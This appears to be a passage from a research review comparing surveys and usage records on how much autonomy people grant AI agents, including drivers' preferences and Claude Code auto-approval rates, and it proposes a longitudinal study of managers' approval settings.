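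Surveys and usage records both show that people give agents less freedom where mistakes could do more harm. Drivers wanted less autonomy for functions they considered risky, and agents in Anthropic's records acted less autonomously with medical records than with meeting reminders. People who had used AI for an activity also wanted it to do more, and experienced Claude Code users turn on auto-approval more often than beginners. Experience may not be the cause, though, because people who like delegating may use agents more.

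Findings differ on how much autonomy people want overall. When Pochampally and colleagues surveyed 64 students to recruit participants, only 6% preferred full delegation, yet even new Claude Code users run about a fifth of their sessions on full auto-approval. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers and found that they viewed automation positively for only 46.1% of tasks. Drivers rarely chose the option in which the assistant acts unless they veto it, although experienced Claude Code users supervise in much the same way.

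The difference may come from the tasks, since a programmer can usually undo a bad change but a driver may not have time to veto a bad maneuver. Claude Code's default of asking before every action also complicates the comparison.

None of these studies recorded people's preferences and then followed the same people through months of real use. Researchers could do this by asking managers which steps they want to approve, setting up their agents accordingly, and recording which settings the managers change and why.
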